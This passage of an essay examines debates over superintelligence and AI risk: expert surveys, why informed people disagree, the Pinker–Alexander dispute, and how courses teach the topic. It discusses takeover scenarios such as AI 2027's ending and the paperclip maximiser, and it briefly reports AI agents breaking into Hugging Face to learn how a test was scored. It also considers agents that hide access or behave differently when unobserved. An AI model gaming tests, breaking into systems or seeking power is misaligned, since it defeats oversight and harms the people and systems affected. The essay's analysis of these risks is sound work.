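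But if people who can hardly remember thinking about the subject give the same figure as everyone else, the figure can't owe much to expertise. AI Impacts itself says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. It argues that they matter because people used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried, and the survey shows this is false.

Some sceptics refuse to take part in expert surveys. Müller and Bostrom invited Hubert Dreyfus, who told them that "even just formulating such a questionnaire is biased and is a waste of time". They pressed 28 other people who hadn't replied and got three more answers, too few to measure the bias from non-response.

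The AI Impacts sample probably also includes too few researchers from the leading companies, because they now publish less in the places where the group finds its respondents. This may bias the results in the opposite direction. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the laboratories. Laboratory staff see unreleased models and internal data, but they have also chosen to work at companies whose plans depend on rapid progress, so it isn't obvious whose view should count for more.

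### How earlier forecasts turned out

Many of Good's contemporaries were more cautious than he was, though critics often treat failed forecasts like his as typical of the field. Müller and Bostrom describe a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973. Michie asked how long it would take to reach machine intelligence at the level of an adult human. The most popular answer, chosen by 25%, was more than fifty years, which has turned out to be right. Another 17% wrongly chose twenty years.

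Experts haven't been especially good at foreseeing the route either. Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI and let people choose several. Cognitive science came first with 48%, followed by artificial neural networks with 40%, faster hardware with 37% and large datasets with 36%. The last three were the main ingredients of the language models of the 2020s, but each was chosen by fewer than half of the respondents.

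Lately, experts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. ChatGPT was released between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, and the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2059 to 2047. Progress that respondents already expected would have given them no reason to move the date that much, though a change in the sample between the surveys may account for some of the shift.

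*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 a quarter of the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. Spread evenly over fifteen years, those forecasts are about 10% and 2% a year. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the problems, and Alpöge and Claude produced a proof of it in November 2026. If the proof is valid and counts as AI's work, it came early enough to surprise both groups, though it was less than a quarter as likely on the lower forecast as on the higher one.

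The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a good reason to distrust confident claims that AI is decades from passing some test, but a weaker reason to move the 2050 date, because models do much better on benchmarks than on the research tasks in companies' own records. An expert who is too pessimistic about test scores could still be right about when AI will outperform professionals in every office job.

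### Why informed people disagree

If disagreement about AI risk came mostly from people not having heard each other's arguments, a long conversation should reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2023 with a group of people worried about AI and a group of sceptics, who spent weeks reading the same material and questioning each other. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

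Finding out what the two groups disagree about is more useful than averaging their estimates, because the result depends heavily on how they are averaged. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. Some forecasters prefer to multiply the two odds and take the square root, because this treats a move from 0.1% to 1% as a large change. That method gives 1.7%. Both methods are reasonable, but the first gives about six times the risk of the second.

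In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They used language models to break guests' statements about AI into premises, then compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones. For each conflicting pair, the models identified the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the two sides agreed on everything else.

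| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 29% | 40% |
| What will happen | 11% | 26% |
| What is true now | 39% | 19% |
| What is good or bad | 17% | 11% |

Guests often discussed present facts but seldom disagreed about them. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanently controlling superintelligence is impossible, because it would be like writing the most complex program ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century. Yann LeCun thinks the catastrophic risks are manageable. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether good AI systems could contain a failure once it had started.

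These results come from guests on one podcast, and language models made the classifications. Two people checked the models' extraction of 200 arguments and had no reservations about 196, but this check did not cover how the models sorted disagreements. Speakers often leave their values unstated, so the models had to infer many of them. Even so, Koçak and colleagues point out that the institute's experiment, which gave people months to bring out hidden values, also traced the disagreement to causes and forecasts.

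Evidence can eventually settle a disagreement about causes or forecasts, but only if people say in advance what would change their minds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that six years of AI progress would soon happen in two. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. When the superforecasters were told to suppose that AI already did better than human researchers on month-long research projects, their median rose to 18%. Their forecast therefore depends on whether AI can do this, which laboratories can test.

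*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that the deepest disagreements aren't technical. It says that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it differ over whether intelligence must be biological, how far ahead anyone can predict, and whether technology tends to accelerate. It concludes that the debate needs a broader idea of expertise. That seems right for at least some of the premises. Someone who trains language models has no special knowledge of how quickly hospitals reorganise, and a historian of electrification can't say whether a training method will produce the goals its developers intended.

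### Explaining a belief instead of refuting it

Critics often explain why people hold a belief about advanced AI instead of addressing its premises. Fisher and Severini collect several examples. The investor Marc Andreessen divides those who warn about AI into naive ideologues and opportunists, such as chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups. The AI critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres hold that techno-optimism is based less on science than on a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism and a second wave of eugenics. Others call belief in the singularity a religion.

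Marketing may explain why superintelligence gets so much attention now, but not where the idea came from. Michie also asked the computer scientists he surveyed about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half called it negligible, but most of the others called it substantial. No company had a superintelligence to market in 1973. The marketing explanation also fits some warnings much better than others. A licensing system might protect large companies from smaller rivals, as some sceptics told TVW, but the halt that Scher's institute wants would take away those companies' main product.

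The comparison with religion works best against people who treat the outcome as certain. Vinge wrote in 1983 that nobody could yet predict the technical processes behind the singularity, but that this was "not important". Ray Kurzweil calls the singularity our "destiny" and sees the growth of order as the purpose of technological change. It is hard to think of evidence that would count against a claim about destiny. By contrast, proof that each generation of AI brings a smaller gain than the last would undermine one of the premises of Chalmers's argument. A resemblance to religion proves little by itself, since floods are a real danger even though many religions have stories about them.

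Fisher and Severini also trace the idea to before computers. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed how often coal production doubled and proposed a law of acceleration. He later applied it to thought, and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. If people have been telling much the same story for over a century, its familiarity isn't evidence that it is true. Agreement among people who all learned it from the same few books is also weaker evidence than it seems, just as ten newspapers that reprint one agency report are only one source. But the history isn't evidence about whether *r* is above or below 1.

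Ideology can be a good reason to distrust someone's view of what a good future would be. If Gebru and Torres are right about the values behind some plans for superintelligence, people who hold those values should not choose the goals of a powerful machine. But that would be an argument for caution, and it assumes that such a machine is possible.

People who expect superintelligence make a similar argument about motives when they say that sceptics are in denial. In 1950 Alan Turing described a "heads in the sand" objection to thinking machines, which held that the consequences would be too dreadful, so we should hope that machines can't think. He thought that people who most valued their own intellect were especially prone to this objection, and that they needed consolation more than refutation. He may have been right about some of his critics, but pointing out that a belief is comforting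 doesn't answer Thorstad's figures on diminishing returns, or Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence that organisations adopt technology slowly. Temperament can just as easily push people towards alarm. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to make modern AI possible, has said that his worry comes partly from being "mildly depressed".

### When a motive matters

The more other people can check the premises of an argument about AI, the less the motives of the person making it matter. If an estate agent says that the roof of a house is sound, his commission is a good reason to doubt him when nobody can inspect the roof, but it no longer matters once a surveyor has inspected it. Similarly, METR's measured time horizons stay the same even if someone at Anthropic likes to quote them.

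Outsiders can't verify much of the evidence about AI research, such as the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Because they can't check that figure, the company's interest in appearing to lead is a reason to discount it. The same interest may affect which results a company publishes, so even accurate results can give a misleading picture.

Bayes' theorem shows how much to discount a claim when the speaker may have a motive for making it. Suppose a chief executive would have a 90% chance of calling her next model revolutionary if it were, and an 80% chance if it weren't. Her saying so multiplies the odds that it is revolutionary by only about 1.1. If an employee would have a 30% chance of warning the public if his company's work were dangerous, and a 3% chance if it weren't, his warning multiplies the odds that the work is dangerous by 10.

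This is why people pay attention to warnings that go against the speaker's interest. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic to make his. Hubinger still works there and has warned about the kind of system his employer builds, but his interests are mixed. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) notes that his job is to make AI systems behave as people want. That job is more important if the danger is greater.

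SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high, and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. His colleague Mary Phuong invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

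The weight of a warning also depends on how many people could have given one. If 5,000 people work at the leading laboratories and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of raising a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99%. One resignation is therefore weak evidence unless we know how many colleagues agree. We can't tell this from the interviews, because Palisade Research, the nonprofit that made them, found people through its own contacts, and those who agreed to talk mostly had something to say. An anonymous survey of everyone at a laboratory, with the exact question and response rate published, would be much better evidence.

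Sceptics have interests too. LeCun has a rival approach to promote, and Andreessen invests in start-ups that regulation might hold back. Those interests are a reason not to rely on their word, but other researchers can test LeCun's claim about the limits of training on text.

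## A worked dispute: Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander, 2026

Steven Pinker is a Harvard psychologist who dismissed fears of an AI takeover in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten* and co-wrote *AI 2027*. On 20 September 2026 Alexander, frustrated by some of Pinker's social-media posts, challenged him to a public debate. Six days later Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), because he thinks debates with an audience vote reward put-downs and reduce a complex issue to two sides. He apologised for any offence but stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". Alexander replied on his blog, and Pinker published a much longer answer on 23 November.

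Part of the dispute is about personal attacks. Alexander accuses Pinker of saying, or repeating others who say, that people like him fear AI only because they are male, and that nobody should trust them because they live unconventional lives. Pinker answers that he attacks ideas, not people, but that isn't quite true of a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), where he complained of the AI-risk community's "bad epistemic habit" and its overlapping membership with other movements. None of this bears on whether superintelligence is possible or dangerous.

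Pinker and Alexander are closer on what is possible for AI than their tone suggests. The introduction to Pinker's essay in the collection *Possible Minds* describes him as a champion of the computational theory of mind, which holds that thinking is a kind of information processing. Someone who believes that can't easily argue, as Lucas and Penrose did, that no computer could match a human mind.

### Intelligence as a quantity

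Alexander takes four arguments from Pinker's letter, beginning with one about what intelligence is. Set out as premises, it runs:

1. Doom scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through people to AI and ends in perfect omniscience.
2. Any real intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly.
3. A system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.
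4. So the superintelligence in those scenarios can't exist.

This argument works against omniscience, but superintelligence is less extreme. Bostrom's definition requires only that a machine greatly exceed people in virtually all domains, and a machine could do that while still being bad at some problems. To rule out superintelligence, Pinker would need to add that the problems machines solve badly will always include many that people solve well. That forecast about machines doesn't follow from the nature of intelligence. The premise about experiments is also a reason to doubt the speed and power that believers expect.

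Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point AI will become more intelligent than people. He accepts that progress will level off eventually but sees "no compelling argument for placing the asymptote at any particular point", such as just below human level.

That is a good answer to anyone who thinks "more intelligent" is meaningless. It is weaker as a forecast, because not knowing where a ceiling lies is no reason to think it is far away. One reason to expect a ceiling near human level is that a model trained to imitate human writing has few examples of anything better. Developers have overcome this limit mainly in fields where a computer can check the answers.

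Alexander also expects an AI that keeps improving to overtake people even at its worst subjects. The date when it has overtaken them at everything then depends on the subject where it takes longest to catch up. Suppose an AI scores 60 at negotiating and 40 at planning experiments, and human experts score 70 at both. If it gains five points a year at negotiating and two at planning, it catches up at negotiating in two years and at planning in fifteen. If its planning score levels off at 65, it never catches up at planning, even if its average score keeps rising.

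The trend has no bearing on Pinker's premise about observation and experiment. A GPT-9 that surpassed every living biologist would still have to wait for the results of drug trials. The premise doesn't rule out superintelligence, but it is a serious objection to any scenario in which such a system transforms medicine within months.

### The machine that could not be large

Alexander mocks the argument about quantity with a 2017 joke paper, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, in which Ben Garfinkel and colleagues pretend to prove that machines will never be larger than humans. As Alexander tells it, the reasoning is that size isn't a single quantity running from microbes through short and tall people to a magical being that fills the universe. A snake can be dozens of feet long but only a few inches tall, and a bubble can have a large surface with almost nothing in it. The supposed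 conclusion is that it is unsophisticated to call any machine "bigger" than a person, even though a cruise ship obviously is.

The analogy holds on the question of coherence. The ship is longer, wider, taller and heavier than any passenger, so nobody has to decide how much each dimension counts. The same kind of dominance answered Kelly's many-dimensions objection. A machine can also be more intelligent than us without being omniscient, just as a ship can be bigger than us without filling the universe.

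The parody exposes a bad argument against superintelligence, but it doesn't offer an argument in favour. The AI of 2026 is more like the snake, far ahead of people in some directions and behind in others, and the paper gives no reason to think that AI will surpass people in every direction, as the ship does in size. Size also has units that everyone accepts, so we can say that a large cruise ship weighs about a million times as much as a passenger, but nobody knows what "a million times as intelligent" would mean. The joke also depends on the fact that large machines already exist.

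### Checking Alexander's evidence

Alexander supports his trend partly by citing Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto. He writes that they found a single factor, "general intelligence", that explains about 80% of the variance in an AI's scores "on any benchmark". The figure is roughly right, but he misdescribes it. The 80% is a share of the differences between models on a particular set of benchmarks, so it is weak evidence of how AI compares with people.

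He says that studies of rats, primates and birds all confirm a general factor of cognition across species, but this goes further than the evidence. Studies of rats compare one rat with another, so they don't help to rank species. Reader, Hager and Laland compared primate species using published reports of behaviour such as tool use and learning from others, and their study supports him reasonably well. MacLean and colleagues compared 36 species, including birds, but on only two tests of self-control, which is too few to establish a general factor.

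He also writes that an internal OpenAI model "recently solved Navier-Stokes", a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. His argument doesn't depend on that claim being true, because nobody disputes that models have become far better at mathematics since 2022.

His least secure claim is that "the same process" that led from GPT-2 to GPT-6 will produce GPT-7, 8 and 9. The early gains came mostly from larger networks and more text, and later ones increasingly from rewarding correct answers and letting models reason for longer. Developers have so far found a new source of improvement when an old one ran short. This gives his forecast some support, but a series of successful inventions is a less reliable guide to future progress than a single continuing process.

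### Pinker's predictions

Alexander says that Pinker has underestimated language models three times. He says that in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, Pinker seemed to find it implausible that AI would become more intelligent than it already was. By 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-3 couldn't reliably say how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and by his account Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. In 2023 Pinker observed that AI still couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

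The 2022 prediction is the clearest failure. Aaronson recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that he and Alexander were more impressed by GPT-3's abilities, while Pinker, Marcus and two others were more impressed by its blunders. GPT-4 could solve the arithmetic problem about trophies. But Pinker also asked in that exchange whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does, and a later model's success at arithmetic doesn't settle that question.

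Whether Pinker's 2023 prediction failed depends on the scale used to measure AI progress. METR's time horizon grew exponentially, doubling about eight times in the three years from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview, but progress on Epoch AI's index has been fairly steady since late 2024. Pinker doesn't seem to have named a scale, so Alexander can't fairly call the prediction a clear failure, though Pinker would struggle to call it a success.

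Pinker has conceded the main point. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news item based on an article in The Decoder, reports that he admitted in the September letter that he had underestimated how capable language models would become. He also hadn't expected AI companies to release products so recklessly.

Pinker's misses are a good reason to discount his view of what the next model won't be able to do, but a poor reason to discount his view of what goals it will have. Suppose a reader in 2022 gave even odds to Alexander's view of scaling and to Pinker's, and thought the next models had a 90% chance of no longer making such blunders if Alexander was right and a 30% chance if Pinker was. GPT-4's success moves the odds to three to one in favour of Alexander's view. But it gave the reader almost no evidence about whether a very capable AI would turn against people, because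 GPT-4 would have added up the trophies either way.

### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

Pinker's best-known argument against the danger is that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. He made it in his 2018 book, in the exchange with Aaronson, where he mocked the idea of a tool with "an alpha-male lust for domination", and again in the September letter. It runs roughly:

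1. An AI takeover requires an AI that wants to dominate people.
2. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and it doesn't include any particular goal.
3. The wish to dominate comes from natural selection, but AI comes from design.
4. So greater intelligence gives no reason to expect a takeover.

The second premise is close to the orthogonality thesis, which people who fear AI also hold. Pinker infers from it that a brilliant machine needn't be hostile, while they infer that it needn't be kind. Both inferences are correct, but neither shows what a trained system will probably be like.

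Pinker's opponents reject the first premise. Commenters on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that he had missed instrumental convergence. A chess program, for example, takes its opponent's queen because that helps it win, without any desire to dominate. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 seem to have done so only to find out how a test was scored.

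This reply defeats the argument as Pinker states it, because an AI could take power as a means to something else. But it doesn't establish the danger, because, as Thorstad points out, power can be useful to an agent that never pursues it. Pinker's case would be stronger if he made this more careful objection instead of talking about alpha males.

### The paperclip machine and *AI 2027*

The letter's chosen example of a preposterous scenario is the paperclip maximiser, an AI that consumes our bodies as raw material. *Enlightenment Now* explains what Pinker finds wrong with stories like this:

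1. The story needs a machine clever enough to outwit humanity.
2. Choosing actions that satisfy several conflicting goals is part of being intelligent.
3. A machine that wrecked the world for the sake of paperclips would be failing at exactly that.
4. So the machine in the story is too stupid to be so clever.

The argument depends on whose goals the machine is balancing. A skilled burglar weighs speed against noise and profit against risk without considering the householder's wishes. A machine could be equally good at balancing its own goals while giving ours no weight, which would make the third premise false. Pinker's argument is stronger if he means that modern AI learns what people want from an enormous amount of human writing, so gross misunderstandings are unlikely. Even then, a machine might understand what people want and give it no weight.

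Pinker also argued in the book that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI wouldn't be foolish enough to give it control without testing it. His concession about reckless releases damages this argument, and probably matters more to the dispute than his concession about capabilities, because it removes one of his reasons for thinking powerful AI would be safe.

Refuting the paperclip story wouldn't refute *AI 2027*. Pinker's November essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), takes on that scenario directly. It opens with the scenario's "race" ending, in which an AI cures most diseases, ends poverty, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people have become an impediment. This AI understands people well enough to win their trust. A critic has to ask whether its training would give it such aims and whether its developers would notice, not whether it could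 plan.

Pinker observes that the forecast gave 2027 as the most likely year, then about six weeks away, and that the authors' median dates were later. But that year was for AGI, and the killing in the story happens in mid-2030, so the world's survival through 2027 would be only weak evidence against that ending. Pinker also puts Alexander's probability of human extinction between one in five and one in three, but those figures come from two different posts. The higher one dates from 2023, and IT之家 gives Alexander's estimate in June 2026 as 20%.

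In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, which introduces a podcast interview with Pinker four days after the November essay, Shermer (2026) raises the fair question of where a figure like 20% comes from. In 2023 Pinker described the reasoning behind such fears as "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". If extinction required five steps, Alexander's 20% would imply an average probability of about 72% for each step, given that the earlier ones had happened. A reader who put each step at 50% would get about 3%. So Pinker can accept that every step is as likely as not and still find Alexander's estimate far too high. But 3% is far from preposterous, and to justify that word he would need much lower figures or a step he could show to be nearly impossible.

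### Whether the warnings help

The letter also contains an argument compatible with all five claims about superintelligence. According to IT之家, Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously. He thinks they should be dealt with through careful safety engineering, supported by independent oversight, accountability and human control, and that dramatic talk of doom doesn't help. According to the same item, many of the people driving the race to release products came from the groups that had warned about the risks.

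That last point is his best evidence. It suggests that alarm can encourage people to build a dangerous technology first, hoping to build it more safely than their rivals. It doesn't show what those people would have done without the warnings, or whether governments would have paid as much attention without them. And even if the warnings did harm, they could still be true.

Good engineering also depends on learning from failures. If AI fails in small ways first, Pinker's programme could work very well, as similar methods have in aviation. But if the first serious failure could be impossible to recover from, engineers have to find the fault beforehand, and Alexander wants more time for this. He favours better safety research together with an international agreement to slow AI down. TheZvi, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, reports that he supports a global pause but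 opposes a strategy that relies mainly on individual companies stopping on their own, because it could put less careful developers in front.

Both men therefore want more safety work, and neither thinks that AI companies can be left unsupervised. They also agree that staged debates are a poor way to find the truth, and Pinker shares Alexander's respect for bets, provided they concern verifiable predictions. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so a useful bet would have to be about an earlier event. The table lists some observations that should shift each man's view.

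| Crux | Should move Pinker | Should move Alexander |
|---|---|---|
| Will one AI surpass people at nearly everything? | A single system beats leading specialists on almost all of two independently chosen lists of 100 tasks | AI's weakest abilities stay below human level for years while its best ones keep improving |
| How much do experiments slow a superhuman researcher down? | AI-led laboratories make discoveries several times as fast without running more experiments | Laboratories add vast numbers of AI researchers but progress hardly speeds up |
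| Will trained AI seek power that its task doesn't call for? | Agents repeatedly gather and hide access to other systems, even after developers train them not to | Several generations of more capable agents almost never do so, including when they have no sign that anyone is testing them |
| Can safety engineering keep up? | Serious breakouts become more common despite independent oversight | Breakouts become rarer as AI grows more capable, without any slowdown |

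## Teaching people to reason about advanced AI

A teacher first has to decide whether to present superintelligence as an open controversy, an established risk, or an example of hype. If she presents it as an established risk, students should learn what causes the risk and how to reduce it, much as they do with climate change. Students who are taught that it is hype should learn who profits from the hype and how to recognize it. Both approaches assume an answer to whether superintelligence is a credible prospect, so a teacher who takes either one needs a good reason to think that anyone can answer that question yet.

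### When to treat a question as open

In 1981 the philosopher of education Robert Dearden proposed that a matter is controversial when "contrary views can be held on it without those views being contrary to reason". Michael Hand, another philosopher of education, defends this test, known as the epistemic criterion. According to EdUHK's *Is there a principled exception to the epistemic criterion of controversiality?* (2025), an announcement of a talk by Hand, teachers should guide pupils to the answer when the evidence settles a question, and otherwise present the rival answers as impartially as they can. Disagreement alone doesn't make a question open. For example, some people deny that the Holocaust happened, but no reasonable reading of the evidence supports them.

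Hand argues that if teachers stay neutral on settled matters, students will conclude that beliefs should rest on agreement instead of evidence. Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, replies that students needn't conclude anything of the kind, since teachers often hold back an answer so that the class will work it out. Hand also argues that a teacher can bring students to believe an unsettled claim only by going beyond the evidence. But if some people reasonably believe the claim, Tillson points out, a teacher could simply pass on their reasons. (Hand, who returned to his critics in *Revisited* (2025), still defends the criterion.)

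Tillson reserves the criterion for claims where a mistake would do serious harm. His example is that smoking causes cancer, which doctors would be wrong to keep to themselves. Doctors know that smoking causes cancer, but the forecast that superintelligence will kill everyone is disputed. Its high stakes therefore don't give teachers who believe it the same duty to say so. Tillson also wants experts to agree before a teacher presses a conclusion, because most teachers rely on other people's expertise. The Nordic experts whom Svenska Dagbladet asked about the chance of an AI catastrophe disagreed, with answers ranging from "low" to 80%.

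"Superintelligence" is too broad for a single verdict. The five claims about it concern its coherence, possibility, date, speed, and power or danger. A teacher can treat part of each claim as settled but should leave another part open.

| Claim | Teach as settled | Leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The idea is coherent | A machine could beat people at every task on a stated list, however anyone weights the tasks | Whether "virtually all domains" means anything definite without a list |
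| It is possible | No accepted law of physics or theorem rules it out | Whether some obstacle that nobody has found yet does |
| It will arrive by a stated date | Experts' dates differ by decades and change with the wording of the question | The date |
| It will follow soon after human-level AI | A feedback loop can slow down as well as speed up | Which of these AI research would do |
| It will be powerful or dangerous | High intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals or bad ones | What it could achieve, and how likely a catastrophe is |

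A question can be open even when the arguments on one side are stronger. A teacher can think it 95% likely that superintelligence is possible and still give full marks to a student who defends Penrose well. She can also tell the class what she thinks. Tillson distinguishes sharing a belief from pressing it on students, though he warns that teachers can also press a belief through small signals, such as nodding at one student and raising an eyebrow at another. Students are free to disagree with a teacher who says "I'd put the risk at about 5%", unless she marks an answer of 20% as wrong.

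A teacher who is already convinced will find the criterion hardest to apply, because the other side will seem unreasonable to her. She can test herself by asking someone who holds the view she rejects for their best argument, then looking for a false premise or a step that doesn't follow. If her only objection is that the conclusion sounds strange, she should treat the question as open.

The education researchers Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy argue that teachers should stay neutral on questions under active political debate, such as those on ballots or before legislatures, even when the evidence favours one side. Whether governments should ban the development of superintelligence is such a question. Teachers don't yet need to decide whether Hess and McAvoy or Hand are right, because the factual case for a ban is also disputed.

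### How existing courses handle it

Teachers can word a question so that it takes a disputed claim for granted. The description of one section of *AI and the Future of Humanity*, at the University of North Carolina (UNC), includes the question "How could we minimize the existential risk of AI to humanity?" Another UNC section begins with whether we *should* minimise it. In the University of Florida syllabus for *AI, Philosophy, and Society* (Grant, 2026), students consider why so many experts fear that chatbots might destroy humanity, then what "we" can do to stop them. A student who thinks the experts are mistaken has to challenge the premise of the second question before she can answer it.

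The order of topics also matters. *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* (2023) describes a fifteen-week course at Queens College in New York for students with no background in AI. They read about the stakes for humanity in week 4 and the risks in week 5, but don't reach Chalmers's argument until week 10, so they spend a month and a half on the consequences of something before examining how likely it is. Four of the readings are by Bostrom, and others are by Yudkowsky, Soares, Ord and MacAskill. The main dissenter is the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in the week on consciousness. Readers of the syllabus noticed the imbalance, and one suggested adding Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

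A course can put the argument first and still leave out important objections. Lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame set out Chalmers's premises clearly, then give an example: a machine with an IQ of 150 takes two years to build one that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The next generation takes one year and the one after that six months, so IQ passes every finite limit within four years. The lecturer calls this a strong argument for a rapid singularity. He considers slower chips, a global catastrophe, an upper bound on intelligence and a decision not to build the machines, but not the possibility that each gain will be smaller than the last.

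A course on existential risk at universities in Groningen and Munich follows Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* and reaches AI in its eleventh class, after asteroids, nuclear war and pandemics. Students can therefore compare AI with dangers widely accepted as real, though Ord's framework shapes the whole comparison. In a closing discussion, they say whether they think working on such risks is worthwhile and whether they are more or less worried than before.

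Some recent courses give sceptics more attention. In the first week of *The Political Economy of AI* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell pairs *AI 2027* with *AI as Normal Technology*. He also assigns an article he co-wrote that treats large models as cultural and social technologies, though he writes that the aim is not to promote his own ideas. Students read the strongest case for slow change before they settle on either view. But most of the course is about chips, capital, energy and work, so it isn't designed to test the philosophical argument.

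*Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, an undergraduate course at the University of Sussex that Dan Williams redesigned in 2025, spends two of its ten weeks on whether AI poses an unprecedented existential risk or is simply another technology. A course with the same title at SUTD, a university in Singapore, starts from twelve common assumptions about AI, which students examine over the term. Its week on existential risk includes the objection that the case for such risk is a slippery-slope fallacy. *Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* assigns part of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, in which Landgrebe and Smith argue at length that human-level AI is impossible. Someone who rejects their argument may still have good reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion.

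A course can also give the subject very little room. *Topics in the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (Stuart, 2026), a University of York reading list, devotes weeks to power and labour, art, war and science. Bostrom's paper on the goals of a superintelligence is one of about twenty recommended readings in the week on intelligence. This is defensible for a general course, but it does little to answer the questions about superintelligence that students who follow the news will have.

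Assessment affects what students practise. The University of Sussex's module page for *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* lists essays as the whole assessment. The 2025 version of the Queens College course, *Phil 122* (Angelou, 2025), gives 40% each to a mid-term and a final and 20% to weekly self-reviews. Neither scheme necessarily shows whether a student can respond to an objection. LaCroix's sample syllabus, *Philosophical Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, gives half the mark to a research paper, divided among a proposal, a draft, comments on two classmates' papers, an abstract and a revised version. The marker can then see how a student responded to criticism.

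After each assignment, Grant picks several students at random to explain their work aloud and answer questions. He passes anyone who can put the argument in their own words. This makes it harder to hand in an essay written by a chatbot and catches students who have copied a conclusion about AI from a podcast without following the reasoning.

### What goes wrong

*Failure Modes of Teaching AI Safety* (2024), by a teacher about to give an AI safety course for the fourth time, lists five faults. Most hadn't occurred in the writer's own classes, so these are warnings from experience rather than research findings.

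The first is that students may come to feel that disaster is inevitable. The suggested remedy is to emphasise the work already going on and tell students that they could join it. That may encourage them, but it also presents joining as the way to relieve a fear that the course caused. It seems better to show how people arrive at the estimates. A student who has varied the probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises and seen the overall estimate move between 1% and 21% knows that the frightening figure is one person's judgement, and knows which premises better evidence or safer engineering could change. She may still be frightened, and teachers shouldn't promise that the exercise will reassure her.

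Another fault on the list is that students finish the course with nothing to do next. The remedy includes further courses, possible careers and activism. The designer of the 2023 course similarly hoped that some students would consider AI safety research as a career. Telling students about jobs is fine, but encouraging them to work on AI safety differs from encouraging medical students to specialise in cancer, because nobody doubts that cancer exists. When a teacher recruits for one side of an open question and also gives the grades, students have a reason to sound convinced. The teacher could keep careers out of assessed work and include options that make sense on several views, such as testing AI systems, forecasting, or studying how firms adopt new technology.

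Some students ask why a course dwells on extinction when AI systems already discriminate by race and sex. The writer recommends presenting discrimination as a form of misalignment that is happening now. This can show that the two problems have a common technical cause, but it doesn't answer the students, who are asking which problem deserves more attention.

The other two faults are easier to fix. Students who know nothing about the history of AI find it confusing to hear that machines might suddenly threaten humanity, so the writer suggests teaching that history first. Some technically minded students get so excited about what AI can do that they overlook the dangers. Giving them many examples may help, provided these include failures as well as successes.

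Teachers can also include sceptics and still treat them unfairly. If the only critics on the reading list dismissed AI in a few angry posts, students will conclude that the critics are foolish. Thorstad on growth and Narayanan and Kapoor on adoption are much harder to answer. A sceptical teacher is also unfair if she represents the other side with a film about killer robots when she could assign Carlsmith.

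### What is known about the methods

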